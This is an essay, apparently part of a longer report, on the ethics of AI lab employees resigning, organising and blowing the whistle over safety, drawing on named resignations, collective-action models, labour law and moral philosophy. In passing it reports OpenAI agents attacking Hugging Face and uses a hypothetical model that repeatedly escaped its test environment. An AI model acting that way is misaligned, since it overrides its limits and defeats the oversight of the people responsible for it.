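Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of its general abilities from huge amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but came to believe that no company could responsibly develop AGI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. If he is right, moving to a more careful lab could not solve the problem.

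On September 8, after four months at Anthropic, he announced his resignation on social media. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan reports that he accused OpenAI's staff of failing to absorb what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to act as responsibly. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private.

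Coxon revealed no secret documents or test results. In Axios' *Scoop* he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His warning therefore rested on his judgement of where the race was heading. Without this admission, many readers would have assumed he had witnessed something worse. The admission also makes his accusation of irresponsibility harder to accept in the ordinary sense. He seems to have meant that joining such a race is irresponsible, however careful a company is.

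Anthropic employees' shares begin to vest after six months, and Coxon left two months before that. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", in reply to people who suspect that talk of extinction is marketing. He still had equity in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as publicly.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence do what people intend. His colleague Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them.

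These endorsements are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, but weaker evidence that the beliefs are true, since all three men worked at the same company and had probably discussed the same evidence. Still, Hubinger's estimate is not far outside the field's usual range. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about humanity losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10 percent.

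Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. Both may have chosen well. Pretraining makes models more capable, while Hubinger's research is meant to make them safer. If Hubinger had also resigned, Anthropic would have lost someone working on the problem that worried them both.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National. On the day of Coxon's announcement, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best released model. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon acknowledged his resignation alone would not slow the race. According to a translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he urged researchers at the labs to consider whether to keep their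 heads down because it was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. So he hoped his resignation would give others a reason to speak up.

### Four more resignations

Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team until he resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he said safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that week. OpenAI lost a critic, but Leike soon joined Anthropic and continued his safety research there. His move also put pressure on OpenAI by strengthening a competitor. Only people who think another lab is doing better can leave in this way.

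Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that he mentioned bioterrorism among other risks and said the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) calls the letter cryptic and notes that Sharma did not specify why he was leaving. Readers had good reason to think he was troubled but couldn't tell what Anthropic ought to change.

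Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, wrote a week after Coxon's announcement that AI had "the potential to kill us all" and that its capabilities were improving much faster than researchers' ability to align it. Asianet Newsable reports that he wanted companies to coordinate and end their "manic race". A day earlier, Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the industry to pace its development. Chughtai and Hassabis were publicly asking for similar things, but Chughtai gave up his job, which made his concern harder to dismiss as public relations.

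David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reports that he wrote in September 2026 that the company was changing significantly by the day, but he didn't know whether it was changing fast enough. By early October he had resigned and published an essay in the *Atlantic* saying that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

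Robinson had considered staying to fight for changes in OpenAI's staffing and culture. But according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he and his colleagues were so busy with the next launch that they had little time for anything so large, and he concluded that companies also needed outside pressure. This is a serious problem for the case for staying, because an employee with access to every important meeting may still have no influence if her ordinary work takes up all her time.

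His essay, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, proposed two changes. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and not to build significantly more capable systems until new science could ensure that models would make safe choices when nobody was looking. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down.

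### Whether resignations change what labs do

Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI is the clearest case of a departure changing a lab's conduct, because the company rewrote its exit agreements after he refused to sign one. But this did not affect how the company built its models.

Less than two weeks after Leike's criticism, OpenAI announced a new safety committee. Altman was a member, so it could hardly act as an independent check on him. Since OpenAI had also just dissolved Leike's team, it is hard to argue that his resignation made the company more careful.

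Four days after Coxon resigned, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The timing suggests that the resignation may have influenced him, and KJZZ reports that it caught lawmakers' attention. But Altman might well have made the same promise if Coxon had stayed. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition about pacing AI development that month, and the day before Coxon's announcement, Pachocki had publicly warned that the world was unprepared. The attack also contributed to Coxon's resignation, so it may have led to both the resignation and the promise.

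No one can separate the dozen or so resignations over Project Maven from the letter with thousands of signatures and the engineers' refusal to build the air gap.

Wiblin, who wants more employees to object and sometimes to resign publicly, argues that such pressure has worked remarkably well for the modest effort involved. He thinks this is partly because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear they will struggle to hire and keep talent if staff come to see them as the villains. This is plausible, given how much labs pay senior researchers. The effect would also be hard to observe, because if an executive drops a reckless plan when he expects three people to quit over it, nobody resigns and the public never hears about the plan. So the lack of clear evidence doesn't show that resignations have no effect, but an employee shouldn't count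 on hers to have one.

She may do better to threaten to resign before she actually does. She can tell her manager which decision would make her leave and what would persuade her to stay. Turner in effect did this when he proposed different terms for Google's Pentagon contract and left only when Google signed. The threat works only if she means it. If she stays after the company ignores it, nobody will take her next one seriously.

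### Whether someone who leaves owes an explanation

An employee who resigns because of a danger stops helping to create it, but she hasn't warned anyone. If she had a duty to warn people before she resigned, she still has it afterward. The NSPE code similarly requires an overruled engineer both to notify the authorities and to withdraw from the project, so leaving in silence doesn't satisfy it.

In one respect, an employee has less excuse for staying silent about a danger after she leaves, because her employer can no longer fire her. She may still fear a lawsuit or trouble finding another job, and she can no longer talk informally with colleagues at work about the danger. She should therefore raise it inside the company before her last day if she safely can.

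How much an employee owes others after resigning depends on why she left. If she knows that a model has repeatedly escaped its test environment and that managers plan to release it anyway, she should tell someone able to act, and at least make sure her successor knows. She doesn't necessarily have to go public, since a confidential report to an official may do more good and put fewer people at risk.

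Someone who leaves because she disagrees with the whole industry's direction usually owes the public less. Most of Coxon's reasons were already public, so he could probably have left quietly without wronging anyone. His best reason to explain himself was that he had heard senior people express fears in private that they softened for the press, which outsiders could learn only from an insider. But a general impression of what colleagues say is a much weaker basis for a duty than knowledge of a particular danger.

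An employee who sounds a public alarm as she leaves owes people enough detail to understand it. Sharma could have said, without revealing any secret, whether something at Anthropic had alarmed him or he was describing the state of the world. He wrote that the safety team was under pressure but gave no example, so his former colleagues had no specific charge to answer. Coxon was fairer to his colleagues because he told reporters what he had not seen as well as what he feared.

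An employee who may want to explain her departure later has to keep her right to speak, as Kokotajlo did, so she should have a lawyer read the exit papers before she signs them.

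## Acting together

Coxon admitted that his resignation alone would not slow the race. Most AI employees are in the same position, because a lab can replace one person or work around her. But a lab could not train its next model if most of its researchers refused, so the staff together may have a duty that none of them can carry out alone.

### Whose duty it is

Suppose a lab needs at least 40 of its 50 specialists for a training run, and eleven of them think the run is wrong. If all eleven refuse, the run stops. But each can truthfully say that her refusal will change nothing unless ten colleagues refuse too. If that excuses one of them, it excuses them all, and the run goes ahead.

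The philosopher Virginia Held discussed a similar problem in a 1970 article. Passengers in a subway car watch one man strangle another and do nothing, though together they could easily stop him. Held thought such a group could be to blame for failing to act. She thought strangers could still be to blame when the right action isn't obvious, for not organising themselves well enough to decide what to do.

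A lab's employees know each other and usually have weeks to act, so they have less excuse than the passengers. But they have no procedure for deciding as a group, and an employee can't work out from "the staff should refuse" what she herself should do. Her duty is to do what she can alone, which is to find out whether colleagues share her concern and tell them what she would do if they joined her. Asking two people she trusts is easy. If she has good evidence of a grave danger and hasn't asked anyone, being powerless is not an excuse she can claim.

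Leading a campaign demands much more of an employee because it can take months and make her a target, so it is harder to show that she has a duty to do it. If she asks her colleagues to join her and none will, she has probably done her share of the group's duty, though she may still have to refuse the work herself.

### Why willing people wait

People who all want to act may still wait for one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she thinks the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks and joins them. Workers have reason to fear being among only a few strikers, so Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

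He imagined 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. The process continues until all 100 have joined.

Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person still acts, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to act. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of people who act falls from 100 to 1.

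The two crowds are almost identical, though outsiders would probably describe the first as a mass movement and the second as one troublemaker among contented people. So one researcher resigning with nobody following her is poor evidence that her colleagues are happy. In this model, the second person to act can also matter a great deal. When Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with Coxon, they may have made it easier for another colleague to speak, whether or not their estimates of the danger were right.

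Real groups may be less fragile than those in Granovetter's model. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates crowds in which people sometimes act a little early or late at random. In one version, someone who wants two others to go first will join after seeing only one about 45 percent of the time. A small amount of this randomness made the outcome depend much less on a single missing person. But a real employee whose residence permit depends on her job is unlikely to join a strike before as many colleagues have joined as she wants.

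### Conditional and anonymous pledges

The people in these models can only watch each other. If they can also talk, each can make a conditional pledge, such as "I will refuse to work on this AI system if 50 colleagues do too." In the crowd that stalled after one person, nobody needs more than 99 others to join. If all 100 give their conditions to someone they trust, that person can tell them that acting together would meet every condition. All 100 can then act without anyone's threshold changing.

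A lawyer outside the company could hold the pledges. She would check that each signer works there, keep the names secret until enough people had signed, and destroy the list if too few had signed by a deadline. The pledge should name the event that triggers it, such as the release of a model that failed its own safety test. Otherwise the signers may disagree about when to act.

Anonymous signatures, like those of four OpenAI employees on the 2024 letter, show hesitant colleagues how many people agree without exposing the signers. But the public can't question anonymous signers, and someone has to verify that they exist.

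### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of that day's signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signers, including 267 who were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

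Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. By one estimate, the signers made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. thezvi quotes these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and points out that the share was much higher among the best-known researchers.

The statement warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then exceed people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the speed of that progress. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that experts think no lab can credibly slow down alone, so the labs want neutral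 rules that bind everyone at once and a way to verify that rivals obey them.

The companies therefore have much the same problem as their employees. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a description of such a race as a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each believes it would do better by defecting. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

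OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools, and Anthropic noted that its chief executive and several of its founders had signed.

### Whether signing is enough

An employee risks very little by signing a letter that her chief executive has signed. Her signature still helps show the public and the government that the concern is widespread. Signing may be enough for someone whose only worry is the direction of the whole industry.

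If an employee knows about a particular danger, signing a general statement does almost nothing to fulfill her duty to warn. Nobody learned from a general statement in July about the agents' messages that some OpenAI employees had noticed in May.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thought the statement was too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately, and its engineers would look bad if they began by promising better commutes. thezvi conceded that the opening sentence was weak but thought the vague wording let people with very different views sign. That is a reasonable compromise for a petition, but signing doesn't reveal whether someone privately thinks the danger is much greater than the statement suggests. On the first day, 70 people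 added public comments, some of which were blunter than the statement.

Coxon, Chughtai, Liguori and Kirsch all signed, but none of them stopped there. All four had resigned by the end of October.

Employees can also hold the companies to the statement they endorsed. Wiblin has since criticised Anthropic for quietly circulating a draft federal bill under which the government could halt a model's training only by taking a detailed case to a single court, and only for 45 days at a time. Anthropic's signers could fairly ask how such a weak power fits the statement they signed, although a company can support a power to halt training and still want a judge to check how officials use it.

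### Scott Alexander's proposal

In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed on Astral Codex Ten that worried AI employees organise, with or without a formal union. He argued that they have far more bargaining power than most workers because so few people can do their jobs. If a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it. He urged them to act soon, since AI may start to replace them as early as next year.

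Their organisation could demand that a company admit independent evaluators by a fixed date, or disclose how it divides its computing power. It could also make deals with staff at other labs. Suppose OpenAI's managers order a switch to an architecture that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because Anthropic might build one first. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if their company built it. If both groups refused to build it, neither company would have to worry that the other would get there first, though Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead.

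There is some evidence for this bargaining power. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to back an auditing bill in California, though OpenAI says its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. But OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang the same week, and Google had earlier fired dozens of workers over protests against Nimbus. White-collar workers in Silicon Valley have mostly stayed out of unions, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026). The power Alexander describes probably belongs to a few senior researchers, and others benefit only if those researchers support them.

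Organising could also make internal reports safer. Alexander warns that an employee who complains internally and later reports the problem outside the company is easy to identify, and that companies check how often each person opened a leaked document. If thirty people sign the internal complaint, managers will find it harder to work out which of them later spoke to an official.

### What American labour law protects

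Alexander is right that employees don't need a recognised union to act together, because federal law protects "concerted activity". The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this law, defines such activity in *Employee rights* as two or more employees acting for their mutual aid or protection regarding the terms and conditions of their employment. The examples in its *Concerted activity* include petitioning for better hours, refusing together to work in unsafe conditions, and going jointly to a government agency or the media about problems at work. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld this protection for seven machinists who had no union and whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop.

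A strike over public safety alone has much less legal protection. According to the NLRB's *Right to strike and picket*, a strike can lose its protection because of its purpose, and a company may lawfully fire workers who join an unprotected strike. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that workers may campaign on wider political questions that affect them as employees, but that some causes are too remote from their jobs to qualify. Reducing the risk of human extinction is probably one of those causes, and Alexander accepts that the law would not protect a strike over it.

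In the earlier example, a lab cut a four-week safety test to one week. If managers make the evaluators work nights to finish, the evaluators can protest together about their hours. If they object only because the model may endanger strangers, the lab can probably fire them for striking. SB 53 may still protect their reports to the attorney general.

Alexander points out that many safety issues are also workplace issues, and suggests starting with the automation of researchers' own jobs. That would give employees a stronger legal position, but people might suspect them of caring more about their salaries than about the public.

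Even a protected strike has risks. If workers strike over pay or conditions rather than the employer's violations of labour law, the company can hire permanent replacements. The NLRB explains that the company can't fire the strikers, contrary to what Alexander thinks. They remain employees and have priority when jobs open up. The law also excludes supervisors, so it may not protect a senior researcher who can hire or discipline her team, and it doesn't cover DeepMind's staff in London.

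### Power, competition and dissent

Successful organising would give a small number of very well-paid specialists power over a technology that affects everyone, and the public could not vote them out. Some officials already complain about this. Curi quotes a source close to the Trump administration who said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, and she notes that the company's top scientists may also have to approve any deal it makes with the government.

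Like the Maven protesters, employees could reply that nobody elected the executives either, but that doesn't show that researchers should take over the executives' power. Employees have a better answer if they demand measures that give outsiders more say, such as access for independent evaluators or the release of test results. Most of Alexander's demands do this. His deal over architectures is harder to defend, because two groups of employees would make the decision themselves. They could answer that they would only be preserving the public's ability to decide later, which is true if the deal is temporary and they announce it publicly.

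Deals between employees of different companies may also break competition law. Alexander says that negotiations between unions get less scrutiny than negotiations between companies, which is broadly correct. In 1941 the Supreme Court largely exempted unions from competition law when they pursue their own interests and don't combine with groups outside the labour movement. Four years later it ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere. If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged their staff to make a deal that the companies could not lawfully make, the staff's deal could be illegal for the same reason. Alexander admits that his example may be on the border of legality, and it is unclear whether an informal safety group would qualify for the exemption.

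Wanting to protect the public may not shield employees from antitrust law if they coordinate across labs. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Employees would be safer asking the government to authorise and supervise coordination, much as the July signers did. The staff of each lab can also publish a list of what they would refuse to build, without promising anything to the staff of another lab.

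Loyalty to the group can silence people too. Just before a strike, a member may not want to say that new tests make the model look safe, or that the leaders are settling for too little. People can also mistake a large turnout for agreement about the evidence. In Granovetter's crowd, the last person joins because 99 others have, so her participation reveals little about what she thinks of the evidence.

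To reduce pressure to conform, members can write down their own estimates of the danger before they see anyone else's, vote in secret, and publish the minority's reasons along with the majority's. Federal law also protects employees who choose not to join, according to the NLRB. The group shouldn't ask anyone to promise to speak only through it, because an employee who fails to persuade her colleagues about a danger may still have a duty to report it herself.

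## How much an employee can be asked to give up

An employee who reports a danger on her own may lose her job for it. Philosophers use the term *demandingness* for the problem of how much a duty can require someone to give up. AI employees face this problem in unusual forms, because some could lose millions of dollars and others could lose their right to live in the country.

### Four views of what duty can cost

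In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer used the example of a drowning child to argue that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. This principle is very demanding, since it requires us to keep helping at least until further help would cause serious suffering to ourselves or our dependants. He also offered a weaker version, which requires us to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant.

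On the strong version of Singer's principle, an employee must accept dismissal if her warning can be expected to prevent something much worse than her unemployment. On the weak version, she must give up luxuries but probably not the income she needs for rent. Singer was writing about donations to refugees, which relieve suffering fairly reliably, but warnings often fail, so the employee has to compare her loss with the harm she can expect to prevent.

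Some philosophers object that if moral standards are too demanding, ordinary people will ignore them. Singer answered that this objection bears only on what we should demand of others, not on what we ourselves ought to do. He also thought that what people can bring themselves to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. For example, resigning from an AI lab probably seems less heroic to an employee after three colleagues have done it.

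In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994), Samuel Scheffler holds that each person may give her own life more weight than an impartial observer would, though not unlimited weight. On this view, an employee may stay silent if the harm she would suffer from giving a warning, multiplied by the extra weight she may give to her own concerns, is at least as great as the good the warning would do for others.

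Suppose an employee's warning would save a fifth of a life on average, and losing her job is one hundredth as bad as a death. If M is 50, her loss counts as half a life, so she may stay silent. If the warning would save two lives on average, she must give it. As Bennett (1989) points out in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, the permission extends beyond self-interest to everything a person naturally cares about, such as her child's well-being.

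Shelly Kagan finds this defence inadequate in *Does consequentialism demand too much?* One of his objections is that a permission to favour oneself could excuse *doing* harm as well as failing to prevent it. An engineer could then keep making a model more dangerous because she wanted the salary. The fixed multiplier is also a problem when the feared disaster is human extinction, because at any plausible M, even a tiny chance of preventing it would outweigh any personal loss. In *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997), Tim Mulgan proposes a permission without this strict proportion. On such a view, the reason to make a sacrifice need not grow in proportion to the good it would do.

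Liam Murphy objects to principles like Singer's because he thinks they are unfair, whether or not they require large sacrifices. *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (Murphy 2000) treats helping others as a joint project. Each person must do what would be her fair share if everyone did theirs, and she doesn't have to do more when others do less.

Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, describes a hard consequence of this. Jane and John come across two drowning children, and each could easily save one. John refuses. Murphy says that Jane need not save the second child once she has saved the first. Horton thinks it is unfair to ask her to do John's share, but that unfairness comes in degrees. On Horton's view, she must make a small extra effort when a life is at stake, but the unfairness may excuse her if the effort would ruin her. A blog post, *Fair shares and others responsibilities*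 (2008), adds that the people still in need shouldn't suffer for John's failure either, and that they would suffer far more than Jane.

Murphy's view would require very little of an AI employee, because a lone warning nearly always makes up for someone else's failure. Her managers should have made the warning unnecessary, and failing that, forty colleagues should have signed the report with her and shared the risk. So she would owe little more than her signature. That can't be right when doing more means sending one confidential letter. Horton's version avoids this problem.

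These three views are mainly about helping people. Murphy's limit applies only to the duty to help, so it doesn't excuse an engineer whose own work creates the danger. A motorist who knocks down a cyclist must stay with him even if that means missing a flight that a passer-by would be entitled to catch.

People who choose a role may also owe more. A firefighter must enter a burning building that a neighbour may stay out of, because she accepted the risk along with the pay and training. A safety evaluator agreed to give an honest account of dangers to the people who decide, and she has to do so even if she loses a promotion. But she didn't agree to become a public campaigner, so her role alone doesn't oblige her to go to the press.

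### What whistleblowers have lost

All four views depend on how much someone is likely to suffer for giving a warning. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers, confirmed retaliation against 17 and could not rule it out for three more, a range of 57 to 67 percent. Harassment was the most common form (27 to 37 percent), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30 percent). At least four people received death threats, including three who worked for private companies.

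Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent of whistleblowers. It made little difference to 23 to 40 percent, and 17 to 30 percent ended up better off. One of the better-off was Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million after exposing a gas company's wrongdoing. She never worked for the company, so she had no job there to lose. Whistleblowing can also damage people's health. Beri and Baker cite research on 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, half of whom reported problems such as insomnia and panic attacks.

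These figures could be too high or too low because the sample contains only famous people whose reports succeeded. The press is more likely to cover an honest engineer who is fired than one whose manager thanks her and fixes the fault, which would make retaliation look more common than it is. But people whose reports achieved nothing may have suffered just as much without ever being proved right.

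Thirty cases is also a very small sample. Even if it were random, 18 victims would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 42 to 75 percent. The cases end in 2020, and 43 percent of them involved governments, which can prosecute people who reveal secrets. An AI employee who plans to accuse her company publicly should therefore treat retaliation as a serious risk, perhaps as likely as not. The cases are of almost no use for estimating the risk of emailing the security team.

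### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Ryan Beiermeister, the senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, was its vice president of product policy. She had objected to the "adult mode" with sexual content that Altman announced for ChatGPT in October 2025, and Sayidali and colleagues write that she also raised concerns about child safety. TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. OpenAI says it dismissed her because of this, not because of her objections. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that she denies having discriminated against anyone.

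At least four explanations fit these facts. She may have discriminated against the man, and OpenAI may have fired her as it would have fired anyone who did the same. The accusation may be false, though the managers who fired her believed it. The managers may have used the accusation as a pretext to get rid of a critic. Or they may have both believed the accusation and wanted to get rid of a critic, and then the question is whether they would have fired her if she had welcomed adult mode.

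The timing doesn't help us tell which of these stories is true. Senior staff at a fast-moving company object to something most months, so nearly any dismissal will follow an objection. Her denial doesn't settle much either, because a guilty person would also deny it. Records of how OpenAI treated other executives facing similar accusations would help, but publishing them would expose the people who complained.

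Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one could prove this was retaliation. OpenAI would also find it very hard to prove to the public that it wasn't. If outsiders assumed retaliation whenever a critic lost her job, any employee facing dismissal could protect herself by criticising something first.

An employee thinking of speaking up should therefore not count on winning her job back. She can improve her chances a little by putting her objection in writing, with a date, before any dispute begins, and by keeping her own record of good performance reviews where company rules allow it. She also has reason to follow minor rules carefully, because a company that wants a pretext can use any real violation.

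### Shares

The most visible loss for many AI employees is equity. Suppose a researcher owns $4 million in vested shares and expects another $12 million if she stays for three more years. If she is fired for warning the public, she will have $12 million less than she expected. That is a loss even though the shares weren't hers yet, because people plan their lives around expected income as well as savings.

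But how far the loss excuses her depends on what she can no longer do. With $4 million she can still house her family, educate her children and retire early. The weak version of Singer's principle would give the lost millions little weight, and even Scheffler's permission would not let her count them as if she were losing her home. The loss counts for more if she has borrowed against the shares to pay for a parent's care. She also has a weak claim to any part of the gain that depends on releasing an unsafe model.

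If the employee planned to give most of the money away, her loss falls partly on the people the charity would have helped, and by Singer's reasoning that should count. But this argument is very convenient for her, because it makes every further year of vesting a good deed. She can take it more seriously if she has already promised a fixed sum to a named charity.

Wealth weakens an employee's excuse for silence, but it also biases her judgement. If her $4 million is still in the company's shares and a scandal would halve their price, she has a $2 million incentive to find the model safe. Companies can fairly answer that shareholders also want to avoid disasters, because they lower share prices. That argument is stronger for accidents likely to happen soon and be traced to the company than for harm that would come after she has sold her shares. To reduce the bias, she could ask herself what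 she would think of the same test results if they came from a competitor, or sell some of her shares when the company allows it.

Employees may be tempted to delay resigning until their shares vest. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* contrasts Coxon, who left before his Anthropic shares vested, with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after vesting. An employee does nothing wrong by waiting two months to vest if her work in the meantime is harmless and the danger is distant. But the vesting date doesn't justify waiting if managers plan to release a dangerous model in three weeks.

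### Careers in a small industry

Someone who specialises in training the largest AI models has perhaps half a dozen possible employers, while a whistleblowing accountant can look for work at thousands of firms. Many of the people who work at those AI companies also know each other. Beri and Baker expect whistleblowers to suffer socially because the industry is close-knit, and at least 47 percent of the people in their sample had been deterred to some extent by social pressure.

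There are so few employers that a researcher who leaves her lab and criticizes it publicly may have almost nowhere else to work. Suppose there are five others. If two won't hire a known critic, and she won't work for two more because she thinks they are even more reckless than the lab she left, only one remains, and it may have no vacancy. Competition can help her, since a rival may be glad to hire a good researcher who left on principle, as Anthropic hired Leike. A rival is less likely to hire someone who disclosed secrets, because it has its own to protect.

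A researcher who warns the public or refuses dangerous work can still teach, join an outside evaluator such as METR or write ordinary software for a bank, so she usually risks her chosen career rather than her livelihood. That is a serious loss to someone who has spent ten years becoming good at one thing, and her career is the kind of personal concern that Scheffler wanted to protect. But the loss is smaller than poverty, and it is an exaggeration to call it ruin.

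### When the job is also a visa

Many technology workers are in the United States on an H-1B visa, which lets a company employ a foreigner in a specialised job. If the job ends, the worker has a *grace period* in which to find another employer or leave. It lasts up to 60 consecutive days, or until her authorised stay expires if that comes sooner. She can use it only once in each period of authorised stay, and it doesn't itself allow her to work (Shen 2026, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*). If a new employer files a petition for her in time, she may be able to start the new job without waiting for approval.

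The grace period covers people who resign as well as people who are fired, according to ETV Bharat's *US Proposes New Rule To Scrap 60-Day Grace Period For H-1B Workers* (2026). It also covers a spouse and children whose status depends on the worker's. Officials can shorten or refuse it, although the law firm Seyfarth says they have rarely done so.

The government wants to abolish the 60-day grace period for workers on H-1B and other employment-based visas. National Law Review's *DHS Seeks to Roll Back Grace Period for H-1B, Other Employment-Based Nonimmigrants* (2026) reports that on September 11, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed that these workers should normally leave the country as soon as their employment ends. The department argues that Congress meant their immigration status to depend on their job. Public comments closed on November 10. El Cronista's *Foreign workers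 who lose their jobs in the U.S. would have to leave sooner* reports that the department had not published a final rule by the end of November, so the grace period still applied then. A worker relying on it would need to check whether the rule has changed since.

Sixty days is already short for a specialist whose interviews may take a month. Zee News' *H-1B workers could lose 60-day job search window* gives the department's estimate that about 65,750 H-1B workers lose or change jobs each year, and that new employers file petitions for about 3,800 of them during the grace period. That is under 6 percent of the total, but the total includes people who moved straight from one employer to another and never needed the grace period, so the share of dismissed workers who find a job in time may be higher.

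Under the Trump administration's proposal to end the 60-day grace period for H-1B workers who lose their jobs, a worker fired on Monday could be in the country unlawfully on Tuesday. She might apply to stay as a visitor, but visitors can't work. Shen, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says that a new employer's petition would then have to wait until officials approved that application. Employers want to hire these workers, so they have their own reasons to oppose the change, but Shen's description still shows how severely a dismissal would affect a family. Prothom Alo's *Trump administration proposes ending 60-day H-1B visa grace period after job loss* mentions people using the 60 days to sell a home or take children out of school.

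### Three employees who know the same thing

Suppose three engineers helped train a model that has repeatedly escaped its test environment. Managers plan to release it next month. All three engineers have objected to their managers and the safety committee, but nothing has changed. About forty people have seen the logs. Each engineer could still write confidentially to an official, or warn the public without revealing secrets.

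The first employee is a well-known researcher with $15 million in the bank. The second joined three months ago, has no savings and owes $120,000 in student loans. The third has an H-1B visa, a husband whose status depends on hers and two children at school.

| View | Wealthy researcher | Indebted new hire | Visa holder with a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, strong version | Report to an official; warn the public if that fails | The same, unless her warning has almost no chance of working | The same, but her family's suffering counts too |
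| Singer, weak version | The same as above | Report confidentially | Report confidentially |
| Scheffler | The same as above | Report confidentially; warn the public only if it would do a great deal of good | The same, with an even higher bar for going public |
| Murphy | Join a report that all forty should sign | The same | The same |
| Stricter duties for contributors | Stop work that adds to the danger; correct any false statement she helped to make | The same | The same, though she may first seek a transfer |

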